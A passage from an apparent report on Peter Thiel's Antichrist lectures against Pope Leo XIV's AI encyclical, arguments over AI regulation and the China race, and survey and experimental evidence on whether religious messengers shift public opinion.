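Thiel adds that the world state might not work, and that an AI could still go wrong under it. He does not want to end all global cooperation. He prefers the question "Antichrist or Armageddon?" to "one world or none?" because two bad options push people to look for a third. His third option is limited globalisation, with treaties negotiated by people who distrust treaties. He also thinks stopping technology would be dangerous in itself, because people in an economy without growth would fight over what already existed and might turn to a dictator.

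In the San Francisco lectures, Peter Thiel called the climate activist Greta Thunberg and critics of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist", according to Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*, which relays The Washington Post's report on the recordings.

### Where the argument comes from

Thiel and Sam Wolfe collect the biblical passages in *Voyages to the End of the World*, an essay published in First Things in October 2025. The prophet Daniel saw a beast with ten horns, which stood for ten kings, and an eleventh, which stood for a king who would subdue them. Early Christian writers took this last king to be the Antichrist. Paul writes of a "man of sin", and Revelation has a beast that rises from the sea. The link with safety comes from 1 Thessalonians 5:3, where Paul warns that destruction will come suddenly when people are saying "peace and safety". Thiel treats those words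 as the Antichrist's slogan, but the verse does not mention the Antichrist.

Thiel takes from René Girard, who taught him at Stanford, the idea of an Antichrist who claims to deliver the peace and tolerance that Christianity only promised. He also uses Paul's idea of the *katechon* (Greek for "restrainer"), a force that is holding the Antichrist back. Farrow writes in *Corrupting the Katechon* that the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced Thiel decades ago to the ideas of Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party and wrote about this restrainer. Thiel thinks anti-communism was the restrainer during the Cold War.

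The 2025 essay fits Leo's fears better than Thiel may have intended. Much of it is about *New Atlantis* (1626), in which Francis Bacon imagines an island with a secretive college of scientists. The college has aircraft, submarines and powerful weapons, and decides which of its discoveries to publish. Thiel and Wolfe conclude that the Antichrist runs it. A reader could easily compare the college to an AI laboratory. Thiel's answer, in San Francisco, was that the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist in the seventeenth or eighteenth century, but today would be someone who wants to stop science.

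Thiel's second essay with Wolfe, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, appeared in First Things in July 2026. Thiel and Wolfe argue that Benedict XVI, pope from 2005 to 2013, believed he was living in the end times and hinted at it for decades. They ask whether Benedict thought his successor, Francis, was the Antichrist, but conclude that he suspected Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who promoted a common ethic for all religions. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, says the essay portrays the Antichrist as a technology regulator. That describes Thiel's lectures, but he and Wolfe do not discuss AI regulation or mention Leo in the essay.

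A writer for VoegelinView thinks the quotations from Benedict prove Thiel's point, but RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist* reports that David Gibson of Fordham University thinks Benedict was writing about the future of the Church, not predicting that the end was near. Thiel and Wolfe also leave out Benedict's 2009 encyclical *Caritas in veritate*, which called for a true world political authority, with disarmament among its tasks. If wanting a world authority marks someone as a helper of the Antichrist, the description also fits Benedict, Thiel's favourite pope.

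### What he has said about Leo

Thiel attacked the encyclical at the Aspen Ideas Festival in Colorado on 30 June 2026, five weeks after its launch. CNN's reporter could take notes but not record. According to The News International's *Tech billionaire accuses Pope Leo XIV of aiding China on AI*, Thiel argued that Americans may listen to the pope about regulating AI but the Chinese government will not, so the pope will slow only the United States. He concluded that Leo was "working for the Chinese Communists". Antena 3's *Peter Thiel spune că Papa e „agent comunist chinez”* reports that Thiel meant Leo was doing this unwittingly, and that the audience laughed. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who shared the stage, thought the greatest danger was that people would abandon the institutions that had sustained democracy.

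In Berlin on 24 September, the day the publisher Axel Springer gave him an award, Thiel called Leo a "useful idiot" for the Chinese Communist Party, meaning someone who serves a cause without realising it. The account comes from *A Useful Idiot for the Chinese Communists* by Hale (2026), whose newsletter campaigns for the pope. Before using the phrase, Thiel said that "maybe it was too harsh". He had earlier used it for Silicon Valley executives who sent technology to China, as the Washington Free Beacon's *Peter Thiel Blasts Silicon Valley's 'Useful Idiots' for Selling Out to China* reported.

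The Nashville charge was about Leo's motives. Politico obtained recordings of the lectures of 28 September and 5 October. Letters from Leo's *In Fourth Attack, Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo XIV of Using AI* quotes Thiel as saying in them that the pope needed "something politically popular to distract from the church's child sex abuse scandals". The dates make this unlikely. Leo raised AI with the cardinals two days after his election, and the Vatican had been holding talks about it since 2016. He has also met abuse survivors several times, including seven at Lourdes the day before the first lecture. Survivors' groups still want him to do more, and they may be right, but that does not show why he wrote about AI.

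There is little evidence that Thiel has called Leo the Antichrist, though many people believe he has. IBTimes UK's *Top JD Vance Donor's Claims That Pope Leo Is 'Antichrist'* relies heavily on Hale, who has written both that Thiel named Leo as a "potential manifestation" of the Antichrist and that Thiel called him a tool of the Antichrist, which are different accusations. Under Thiel's theory, a pope who asks for international rules on AI would be a helper of the Antichrist, much like Thunberg.

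### Replies from the churches

Two Catholic universities distanced themselves from Thiel's lectures in Rome. The Angelicum, where Leo wrote his doctorate, denied reports that it would host them, and the Catholic University of America said it was not a sponsor (Lamb, *Peter Thiel’s secret lectures on Antichrist in Rome spark debate*, 2026). Paolo Benanti, the friar who had signed the statement on superintelligence, compared Thiel's plan to a "theological regime change" (e-flux, *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*, 2026). Thiel later complained that a priest who had not attended, presumably Benanti, had publicly wondered whether to burn him at the stake for heresy.

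*Avvenire*, the Italian bishops' newspaper, complained that Thiel's Antichrist could be "anyone who places limits on unlimited progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The newspaper thought he wanted to replace democracy with an elite that would guard humanity against the Antichrist. The evangelical theologian Leonardo de Chirico shares some of this suspicion. In Evangelicals Now's *The Antichrist?* (2026), he describes a movement that mixes ideas about the end times with rule by the rich.

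Gibson finds Thiel's theology less original than it looks, calling it "a fairly standard-issue American evangelical worldview". He points out that the end times have preoccupied American Christians from the revivals of the eighteenth century to the *Left Behind* novels. Thiel told the Hoover Institution that people should worry more about the Antichrist than about Armageddon because nobody worries about the Antichrist, but this history suggests that many people do. Even if nobody did, that could be because the danger is unlikely. A world state does not look close, given that the UN's regular budget is smaller than that of New York City's police department.

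Catholic doctrine could also support the opposite conclusion. LifeSiteNews' *Peter Thiel* quotes the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, which describes the Antichrist's deception as "a pseudo-messianism by which man glorifies himself in place of God". That description could apply equally to a world government that promised perfect safety and to a company that promised to abolish death.

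Lichtenberg objects that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses. He grants that Thiel may be sincere, and a convenient argument can still be sound. His better point is that legislators can hardly bargain over an audit rule if opponents say it prepares the way for the Antichrist, whereas they can discuss whether it is too expensive.

Even so, part of Thiel's argument doesn't depend on an interest in prophecy. *Peter Thiel talks about the Antichrist*, a sympathetic account in the Christian magazine WORLD, summarizes it as the claim that people who fear the risks of freedom will give it up for safety. The US Congress, for example, passed the Patriot Act, which greatly widened government surveillance, six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. Solovyov's tale also contains a warning for the Vatican. His Antichrist wins over most Christians by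 offering each church what it has always wanted, and people with things to offer have been visiting the Vatican for ten years.

### The race with China

The China story does not depend on the Antichrist, and many people who have never heard of Solovyov believe it. In this story, two countries are competing to build the most capable AI, and the winner may gain a lasting military and economic lead. If the United States holds back, the lead will pass to a one-party state that censors its press and watches its citizens closely. Restraint would then increase the concentration of power that Leo fears. The story also exposes a weakness in moral appeals, which work best where people are free to listen to them and press their governments to act. The evangelical ministers who wrote to Trump in 2025 had a similar reason for saying that America must win.

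Thiel's argument is strong against America stopping alone, but weaker against the international rules Leo asks for, which would apply to both America and China. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties while each thought the other was a menace, and they relied on satellites and inspectors rather than trust. It is uncertain whether China would accept and keep similar rules for AI, but Thiel assumes that it would not. He also assumes that the winner could control what it had built. If Stuart Russell is right that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, the first country to build it would also be the first to have an accident with it.

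Thiel told the Hoover Institution that the United States is "a natural candidate for both" the Antichrist and the restrainer, because it leads globalisation and also leads the resistance to it. A country with a decisive lead in AI would have the means to become the world state he fears. He would probably prefer an American world state to a Chinese one, but by his own reasoning no power should be without a rival.

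### The cost of delay

On 7 November 2025, Leo posted on X a passage from his message to the Builders AI Forum in Rome, asking people who build AI "to cultivate moral discernment as a fundamental part of their work". Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, replied with a picture of a magazine journalist interviewing the actress Sydney Sweeney, a meme then used to ridicule earnest, disapproving questions. Christians and people in the technology industry criticised him for mocking a mild request, and he deleted the post.

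Andreessen's joke contained no argument, but he had made one two years earlier in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives", and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is a form of murder. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year. If AI drivers would halve that number, each year of delay means about 600,000 more deaths, and nobody will know which of the dead AI would have saved. Regulators get blamed for approving dangerous products but seldom for delaying good ones, so they have a reason to be too slow.

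Delay can also save lives. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies, most of them in countries that had allowed its sale. The campaigners can answer Andreessen with their own arithmetic. If a year's delay lowered the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save an expected 80 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive, more than the about 60 million that a technology that ended all death would save in that year. But nobody can measure how much a delay would lower the risk. If it is by a thousandth of a point, the delay would save an expected 80,000 lives, far fewer than the AI drivers would, and Andreessen would have the better case.

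### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen has also given the best-known version of the charge that safety warnings serve big companies. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had noticed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on principle, and bootleggers because they sold more when the shops were closed. Andreessen thinks the AI debate has Baptists, who sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and bootleggers, the heads of companies that would profit if regulation kept out competitors. He expects the bootleggers to get what they want. Christopher Olah's appearance at the encyclical's launch could illustrate his argument.

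A company with hundreds of lawyers can comply with a complicated law more easily than a start-up can, and there is evidence that rules can favour large companies. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the companies that supply websites with tracking and advertising tools when the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018. Within a week, websites had cut the number of suppliers they used for European visitors by about 15 per cent, and the market had become about 17 per cent more concentrated. Google gained ground on its smaller rivals.

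Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small firms. California's 2025 law on advanced AI puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The charge also fits some proposals much better than others. An established company might welcome an expensive licence, but it would gain little from a prohibition on superintelligence, which would stop its own most ambitious work first. If Leo's demands are good for the public, they remain so even if Anthropic also profits from them. Legislators would have to look closely at the details that companies suggest.

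### Could anyone safely restrain AI?

One argument underlies these stories and doesn't depend on the Antichrist, China or anyone's motives. A body strong enough to stop every company and state from building a dangerous AI would be stronger than all of them in that respect, so an attempt to prevent concentrated power would create another concentration of it. Whoever ran the body could use its inspectors, data and powers of punishment for other purposes.

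Leo shares some of this fear. Nolan (2026), in *Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo of Serving as Chinese Communist Agent*, quotes an earlier Breitbart review of the encyclical, in which the reviewer noted Leo's distrust of uniformity and cited his description of Babel as having "a single language, a single technology, a single direction". Benedict stated the danger more plainly in *Caritas in veritate*, writing that global governance must respect subsidiarity or it could become "a dangerous universal power of a tyrannical nature".

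How much power the body needs depends on its job. Leo wants shared standards, independent oversight and clear accountability, so that people can challenge decisions about AI and get a remedy. National courts and regulators could do most of that, with an international body to agree the standards and check that countries apply them. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar for nuclear material. It has inspectors but no police, and nobody seriously fears that it will take over the world. It also could not stop North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, from testing a bomb in 2006.

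The oversight Leo wants could survive a failure of that kind, because one country with badly run hospital software does not endanger the others. But if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone, the body that enforces the campaigners' ban must succeed everywhere and for as long as the danger lasts. Thiel's objection is therefore much stronger against a ban on superintelligence than against anything Leo has requested.

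The campaigners' best reply is that inspectors could monitor chips and data centres without monitoring everyone's computers, because training the most capable models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips that very few companies make. But if researchers learned to train dangerous systems with far less computing power, inspectors would have to look in many more places, and the inspecting body would come closer to the one Thiel describes.

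Thiel's interviewer asked him about subsidiarity, the Church's own safeguard, and cited the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule, who accepts very large government if it follows Christian ethics and respects subsidiarity. Thiel replied that "the devil is in the details". He said that once people treat nuclear weapons or the climate as an absolute emergency, the decisions go to the top and are not left to the city of Palo Alto.

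The European Union offers some evidence. Subsidiarity has been part of its treaties since 1993, and since 2009 national parliaments have been able to object formally when they think a proposed law belongs at a lower level. Only three proposals have drawn enough objections to force a review. The European Commission withdrew the first and went ahead with the other two. The parliaments had no veto, and the Commission itself decided whether their objections were valid. A world body for AI could work the same way unless its founders gave members a right to refuse its decisions, but a member could also use that right to protect a dangerous laboratory.

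Leo has not said how to resolve this conflict, who would appoint the overseers, who could dismiss them, or what they could do if the US or Chinese government refused to let them in. The campaigners who want an agency with enforcement powers have the same questions to answer, with more at stake.

Thiel has not said what should restrain a company. Letters from Leo's *Peter Thiel Accuses Pope Leo XIV* reports that he claimed at Aspen, without offering evidence, that Anthropic was "winning the AI race" and would rig the 2028 American elections for the Democrats. If he believes that, he too fears that a private company has too much power over AI. Voters would normally ask a regulator to deal with such a company.

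## Do religious messengers and stories change public opinion?

No poll so far can show whether Leo's encyclical changed what anyone thinks about AI. Pollsters surveyed Americans shortly before and after he published it in May 2026, but did not ask the same questions about AI both times. The closest precedent is *Laudato si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment, which several teams of researchers had prepared to study. American Catholics became more concerned about climate change over the following months, by about ten percentage points on some questions. But other Americans also became more concerned, and conservatives who had heard about the encyclical considered Francis less credible on the subject than conservatives who had not.

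### Polls on Leo and AI

ACS Technologies, a company that sells software to churches, ran the main survey from before the encyclical. In March 2026 it asked 1,500 Americans, about 315 of them Catholic, about honesty, friendship, faith and AI. According to Ignitum Today's *New Research from the American Beliefs Study Offers Insight into Catholic Views* (2026), Catholics welcomed AI as a tool for ministry but not as a substitute for human connection, so many of them already agreed with Leo. ACS has an interest in that answer, because churches that are comfortable with technology are better customers. A second survey of the same people would show whether they have changed their minds since the encyclical.

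The Economist and YouGov polled Americans from 29 May to 1 June, the week after the launch, and Scanlon reported the results in *Poll*. Of those polled, 65 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly, 61 per cent agreed with Leo that people can use aspects of AI for good as long as human dignity is protected, and 83 per cent agreed with his statement that AI does not feel joy or pain. Leo's views are clearly popular, but Scanlon gives no earlier figures, so the results don't show whether he made them more popular. The statement about dignity is also hard to reject unless one is against AI altogether. A pollster could test Leo's influence cheaply by removing his name from the statements shown to half the respondents.

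Pope Leo's warnings about AI matched Americans' views, according to the Weirton Daily Times' *Pope's AI warnings match Americans' responses; Cabinet reaction mixed* (2026). This gave him a sympathetic audience but left him fewer people to persuade. Six months before the encyclical, a YouGov poll reported by Transformer found that 57 per cent of voters already opposed a bill that could stop states from regulating AI.

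The largest survey was about Leo himself. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026) reports that 78 per cent of American Catholics had a favourable view of him, down from 84 per cent the previous August. Pew interviewed 9,750 adults, including 1,848 Catholics, between 26 May and 1 June. The share with an unfavourable view rose from 6 to 22 per cent among Catholics who are Republicans or lean that way, and from 2 to 5 per cent among Catholic Democrats.

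Leo and Trump's public quarrel in April over the war in Iran is a more likely cause of the fall than the encyclical, although the interviews began the day after the encyclical's launch. In a Pew survey, 39 per cent of Catholic Republicans said Leo had been too critical of the administration. The quarrel could still affect the debate about AI, because people who now like the pope less over Iran may be less willing to listen to him about technology.

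In that same week, 9 per cent of American Catholics told Pew they had never heard of Pope Leo, as did 12 per cent of those who seldom or never go to Mass. In June 2025, Sacred Heart University (2025) had found that 81.4 per cent of American adults were aware of his election. Fewer people will have heard of the encyclical than of the pope. None of these pollsters reported how many people trust the pope, or their own priest or pastor, on AI.

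### Memes and margaritas

The claim that Leo has won over the young and the non-religious rests on social media posts. *The Pope quoted Gandalf, called AI a Tower of Babel* (Fauria, 2026), an Associated Press story that Fortune also ran, describes how a meme account with more than 3 million followers captioned a post "Love my woke pope (I'm not even Catholic)". Another user joked about feeling the atheism leave his body. Isabel Thurston, a 27-year-old comedian from Boston, filmed herself and a friend drinking margaritas while they studied a printout of the encyclical, and the video had more than 3 million views on Instagram.

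Thurston is herself Catholic. Her view counts also measure the number of plays rather than the number of viewers, and Instagram shows videos to users who are likely to enjoy them. Fauria quotes a historian of religion, Robert Orsi, who thinks many people who drifted away from the Church are now wondering whether it has something to say to the modern world. He may be right, but this is only his impression. America Magazine's *Why Pope Leo’s A.I. encyclical is resonating with tech leaders* (2026) mentions young Catholics in its full title and introduces a podcast conversation with the theologian Anna Rowlands. To find out whether young people's opinions changed, researchers would have to ask them what they had heard, what they thought of it and whether they had thought the same in April.

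The posts are better evidence that people noticed the document than that it changed their opinions. Few papal documents become jokes on Instagram within a week, and people have to come across a document before it can persuade them.

### The precedent of *Laudato si'*

Francis published *Laudato si'* on 18 June 2015 and visited the United States that September. *Polarized U.S. publics, Pope Francis, and climate change* (Landrum and Vasquez, 2020) describes how American scholars rushed to collect data. They wanted to know whether there would be a "Francis effect", and above all whether conservative Catholics would become more concerned about climate change.

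Edward Maibach of George Mason University and colleagues there and at Yale used a panel, which means that they questioned the same people twice. Commonweal gives the sample as 905 people, 222 of them Catholic. The first round ended in March 2015, and the second ran from 30 September to 19 October. National Catholic Reporter published the main figures:

| Share of people who | All Americans, autumn 2015 | Change since spring | Catholics, autumn 2015 | Change since spring |
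|---|---|---|---|---|
| thought global warming was happening | 66% | +4 | 74% | +10 |
| were concerned about it | about 60% | +8 | about 60% | +11 |
| expected harm to the world's poor | 61% | +12 | 62% | +20 |
| expected harm to future generations | 50% | +11 | 51% | +13 |
| had heard of the encyclical | 19% | +14 | 24% | +16 |

Catholics moved further than Americans in general on every question. The gap was eight points on harm to the poor, Francis's main theme, but only three on concern about climate change. *The Francis Effect* (Maibach et al., George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication, 2015) concludes that the pope contributed to the change.

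That reading is reasonable, but the sample included only 222 Catholics, so the margin of error on any one percentage is almost seven points, although a panel measures change more precisely than two separate polls would. The second round also came just after Francis's visit, so the researchers could not separate the encyclical's effect from that of the television coverage of his address to Congress. Pollsters at the University of Michigan and Muhlenberg College thought that drought and people's own observations of the weather had also changed opinions that year.

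People's own accounts of why they changed their minds are less reliable. Religion News Service's *Pope moves needle on global warming a little* (2015) reports that some 35 per cent of Catholics said the pope had influenced their views on global warming, but 23 per cent chose "a little" and only 6 per cent chose "a lot". About half of those who reported an influence said it had made them more concerned. Yet only 4 per cent of Catholics surveyed said their views had changed in the past year. Some of those who reported an influence may have felt that Francis strengthened a view they already held, and others may have wanted to be polite about him.

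The clergy mostly did not pass on the pope's message about global warming. By autumn, 56 per cent of Catholics had come across his views in the media, while about 20 per cent had heard them discussed at a religious service. Danielsen, DiLeo and Burke (2021) later examined 12,077 columns that American bishops wrote for their diocesan newspapers between 2014 and 2019, and found that 93 mentioned climate change.

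The message may have worked better among Catholics who attended church regularly. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, used Maibach's panel to compare Catholics who attended at least once a week with everyone else. Support for action on climate change rose more among the weekly attenders, and the difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. They also became more inclined to call global warming a religious issue, and those who had doubted that it was happening became less doubtful, but these two results were weaker and not significant at that level.

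Schonfeld and Winter-Levy also found that Catholics who became surer that the planet was warming tended to want more done about it, whereas seeing action as a religious duty added little. This is a working paper about a small group. If a third of the panel's Catholics went to Mass weekly, the main result rests on about 75 people, and the result about doubters on far fewer. The researchers also have to assume that nothing else in 2015 affected churchgoing Catholics differently from their neighbours.

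If they are right about facts, Leo has a harder task than Francis had. Francis could cite what he called "a very solid scientific consensus" that the climate was warming. Leo had no such consensus on AGI, and his encyclical relied mostly on moral argument. He made a more factual appeal in September 2026, when he said that experts' fears about AI are not "fake news", but this was a single sentence spoken on an aeroplane.

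### How a message can cost the messenger credibility

A study from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center had a less encouraging result. *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) used telephone interviews with 1,381 people in the week before the encyclical and 1,374 people about two weeks after it. The researchers found no broad effect on concern about climate change, but they did find a wider political divide among the 851 respondents who had heard of the encyclical or the plan for it. Liberals who knew about it were more concerned than other liberals, and conservatives who knew about it were less concerned than other conservatives.

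Catholics followed the same pattern as everyone else. Conservative Catholics who had heard of the encyclical also rated Francis as less credible on climate change, while liberal Catholics who had heard of it rated him as more credible. In Li and colleagues' explanation, a conservative Catholic whose pope disagrees with his party can resolve the conflict by changing his mind about the climate, the party or the pope's competence, and the last is the easiest. Prominent Catholic politicians had already suggested doubting the pope's competence. Jeb Bush, who was running for president, said he did not get his economic policy from the pope.

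This study is weak evidence that the encyclical backfired, though it is often cited as proof. The researchers did not decide who heard about the encyclical. People with strong opinions follow the news more closely, so the respondents who had heard of it may already have been more divided. To check, the team interviewed 602 people both before and after publication. The 175 who learned about the encyclical between the two interviews did not become significantly more divided about climate change, and concern hardly changed. Respondents again adjusted their view of the pope's credibility to suit their politics, though conservative Catholics seemed rather less willing than other conservatives to rate him less credible.

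A simple calculation shows why the two results can differ. Two hypothetical readers each think there is a 50 per cent chance that the pope is well informed about the climate. They assume that a well-informed pope would be right nine times out of ten, and an ill-informed one half the time. The first reader is 80 per cent sure that warming is a serious danger, and the second is 20 per cent sure. Both then hear the pope say that warming is a serious danger.

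By the ordinary rules of probability, the first reader should become about 90 per cent sure of the danger and 60 per cent sure that the pope is well informed. The second should become about 37 per cent sure of the danger, but his confidence that the pope is well informed should fall to 34 per cent, because he still thinks a well-informed man would probably have said something else. So it is reasonable to trust someone less after he contradicts you, even if he has slightly changed your mind.

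A person may become less worried about climate change after Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical because he defends the view of the people he votes with, or because he hears about the encyclical from a radio host who spends an hour attacking it. Both were plausible in 2015, when Rush Limbaugh and other conservative broadcasters were calling Francis a Marxist or something close to it. Landrum and colleagues, who used Annenberg interviews, reached a similar view. The Annenberg Public Policy Center quotes their conclusion that people accepted or rejected the message based on how credible they thought the pope was.

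Other pollsters found that Francis had gained more admirers than he lost. In the Michigan and Muhlenberg survey of 911 adults, 27 per cent said his stand on climate had improved their opinion of him and 6 per cent said it had worsened it. Even among evangelicals, 18 per cent thought better of him and 10 per cent thought worse. Brookings' *The Francis effect on the greenhouse effect* concludes that he strengthened his own public support. But people can like a pope for speaking up without thinking he knows the subject. YouGov found that about a third of Americans, and nearly half of Republicans, did not trust him at all to tell the truth about climate change.

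AI was a less partisan issue in May 2026 than climate change was in 2015. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice had signed the same statement on superintelligence, and most voters wanted AI development to slow down, so a Republican could agree with Leo without disagreeing with his neighbours. That may be changing, since Trump has called the idea of AI going rogue a hoax. If Republicans come to see worry about AI as a Democratic attitude, Leo will face the problem Francis had. He already appears to have lost some of their goodwill, according to Pew's figures.

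### Experiments with the pope as messenger

Experiments give stronger evidence of cause and effect because researchers decide who gets the message. One team asked a national sample of 1,212 American adults about climate change, after first drawing some participants' attention to Pope Francis. Those participants, particularly Republicans, were more likely to see climate change as a moral issue. The Democrats among them also felt more personally responsible for causing the problem and for helping to solve it. The effects were stronger among people who already knew the Pope's views, which suggests that the researchers had mostly reminded them of those views. This influence is modest, but newspapers and priests can repeat the reminder many times.

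In *Pope Francis, climate message, and meat tax*, Mrchkovska, Dolšak and Prakash (2023) asked 1,200 people in Italy to support a petition for a tax on meat. Some read a moral message from Pope Francis, some read one from a philosophy professor, and others read one with no messenger named. Neither the pope nor the professor significantly changed support for the petition overall, although highly religious people reacted differently from the rest.

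The two experiments measured different things. People can agree that climate change is a moral issue without paying anything, but a meat tax would make their food more expensive. Leo's general statements about human dignity resemble the moral claim, while a law that delayed a popular chatbot or raised its price would resemble the tax. His figures of 61 and 83 per cent in the Economist/YouGov poll are therefore weak evidence of how many people would accept such a law.

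### Moving people who already agree

A pope may do more by getting sympathisers to act than by converting opponents. Myers, Roser-Renouf and colleagues (2017), in *Exposure to the Pope's Climate Change Message Activated Convinced Americans*, also used Maibach's panel. They examined whether people who heard more of Francis's message were doing more by the autumn, after controlling for what each person had been doing in the spring.

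Myers and colleagues found that, among people already worried about climate change, those who had heard more from Francis were more willing to join a campaign and more likely to have bought from companies that were helping to address it. They found weaker evidence that these people had boycotted companies that were not. They found no effect among people with little prior concern, and no significant effect on contacting government officials, which few people do. In the spring, 25 per cent of Americans said they had boycotted a company over climate change in the past year, but only 8 per cent said they had contacted a legislator to support action.

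All of this depends on what people remembered and chose to report. Someone who likes to appear well informed and public-spirited might exaggerate both how much he had heard from the pope and how much he had done. The pattern still makes sense, because hearing a pope ask for action gives a worried person a reason to do what he already half intended.

It is also relevant to the religious projects that the Future of Life Institute funds. An eight-week course may turn a member of the congregation who already worries about AI into a volunteer, but may do little for one who has never worried about it. The organisers of the pilot in churches and mosques on the West Coast want people to comment on public policy, which is close to the one activity that Francis did not measurably increase. They will probably have to make commenting very easy, for example by having people write their comments together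 after a service.

### Did it last?

Maibach's second round ended about three weeks after Francis's visit, so his panel cannot show whether the effect outlived the news coverage. A 2022 Pew survey found that about four in five Catholic Democrats called climate change an extremely or very serious problem, compared with about one in four Catholic Republicans. Any narrowing of the political divide among American Catholics due to *Laudato si'* was therefore small. Before Leo's encyclical, Transformer wrote that *Laudato si'* had moved the polls slightly but could hardly be said to have had a long-term impact.

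Judging the document by polls may be too harsh, since it was meant to be used for decades and polls of individual opinion don't capture a religious order selling its shares in oil companies or a diocese putting solar panels on its schools. But anyone who expects Leo's encyclical to shift American voters permanently will have to explain why its effect should outlast that of a similar text by an equally popular pope.

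### Do stories persuade better than figures?

Psychologists have a plausible explanation for why stories persuade. Readers who are absorbed in a story, a state Melanie Green and Timothy Brock called being "transported", pay attention to what happens next and are less inclined to argue. They may also come to care about a character and adopt some of that character's views.

Persuasive stories have real but fairly small effects. Braddock and Dillard (2016) combined the results of many experiments that compared people who had received a persuasive story with people who had not. The average correlation between getting the story and moving towards its point of view was 0.17 for beliefs (37 comparisons, 7,376 people), 0.19 for attitudes and 0.23 for behaviour, though the behaviour figure comes from only five comparisons. With a correlation of 0.17, a randomly chosen person who got the story would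 be closer to its view than a randomly chosen person who did not about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the story had no effect.

A story could persuade people more than no message at all and still persuade them less than a good statistic. Zebregs and colleagues (2015) pooled 15 studies that compared stories and statistics directly, and found that statistics did more to change beliefs and attitudes while stories did more to change what people intended to do. Freling and colleagues (2020) looked at 61 studies and found that statistics usually had more influence, but that anecdotes had more when people were emotionally involved, as when the threat was severe or the subject was their own health.

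Megan Garcia's account of her son's death fits those conditions very well. It involves a severe threat, a child, and a danger that parents can imagine in their own homes. Leo's use of Babel does not fit them, because it is a short allusion to a story people already know, with no character for them to care about. Research on narrative persuasion offers little evidence on whether such allusions work. *Slaughterbots*, the campaigners' film about killer drones, is much closer to the kind of story psychologists test.

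Most of these experiments measured people's views minutes after the story ended. A better test for churches is a set of three field experiments that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2020, in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 American voters about unpopular groups such as unauthorised immigrants. Conversations that contained only arguments had no effect. When the canvasser and the voter also told each other about their own experiences, and the canvasser listened without judging, voters became less hostile, and the change lasted at least four months. The effect was small, about 0.08 of a standard deviation, but parishes and mosques already have groups of people who know one another and are used to talking about their lives, and a campaign would not have to hire them.

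### Stories about AI

Critics of the AI safety campaigners have long worried that stories about extinction distract people from discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, they showed news headlines to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The headlines presented AI as a possible catastrophe, a source of harm today or a benefit.

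The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. That weakens one defence of Leo's silence on superintelligence, that the subject would distract from present harms. Whatever they had read, people remained more concerned about present harms than about extinction, which gives the campaigners a reason to be modest.

However, a headline is very little exposure. Someone who reads twenty articles about superintelligence and none about hiring software may well end up with different priorities, and so may a legislator who has only one afternoon for AI. The experiments measured worry, which may be easier to increase than a parliament's time for debate.

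No published experiment appears to have tested a pope, a pastor or an imam as a messenger on AI. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by showing people one of Leo's sentences, such as the one in which he prefers reliable systems to powerful ones. They would attribute it to the pope for some people, to a computer scientist for others and to nobody for the rest. They would then ask what people thought of a specific law and of the speaker, and ask again a month later.

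Small changes in opinion are hard to detect. Suppose 65 per cent of Catholics support a law and Leo's name would raise that to 68. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 4,000 Catholics in each of two groups, four times as many in total as Pew had in its survey. Catholics are about a fifth of American adults, so a pollster who contacted people at random would have to interview some 40,000 to find enough of them. A panel like Maibach's would need fewer people. Ordinary polls will probably miss an effect this small, so a report of "no change" among Catholics would not prove that there was none.

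### What a few points would mean

Catholics made up 21 per cent of the respondents in the study by Li and colleagues. On the generous assumption that Leo raises support for a law on AI by five points among American Catholics, and that they vote at the same rate as everyone else, support in the whole electorate would rise by about one point. Around 155 million Americans voted in 2024, so one point is roughly 1.6 million people.

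If he moved only Catholics who go to Mass every week, and they are 30 per cent of all Catholics, the gain would shrink to about a third of a point, or half a million people. There could also be a backlash. Pew Research Center counts 51 per cent of Catholics as Democrats or leaning that way and 45 per cent as Republicans. If the Democrats moved eight points towards the law and the Republicans four points away from it, the net gain across the electorate would be half a point. The law might then be harder to pass, because Republican members of Congress would hear from Catholics who were less sympathetic to it than before.

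Non-Catholics could matter nearly as much, because they are almost four-fifths of the electorate. A one-point shift in their opinion would add about 1.2 million people. This is one reason to take the jokes on Instagram seriously, although nobody has measured their effect.

People who agree with a message about AI also may not vote on it. In September 2026, several polls found that voters were worried about AI but still ranked economic issues first, according to Scanlon (2026) in *Washington Letter*. If one in fifty of the 1.6 million newly persuaded people based their vote on AI, that would be about 32,000 votes, or about 75 in each of the 435 congressional districts. Seventy-five votes rarely decide an election to Congress, but a representative who got 75 letters about one bill in the same week would probably ask an assistant to look into it.

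## Have policymakers acted on what religious bodies said?

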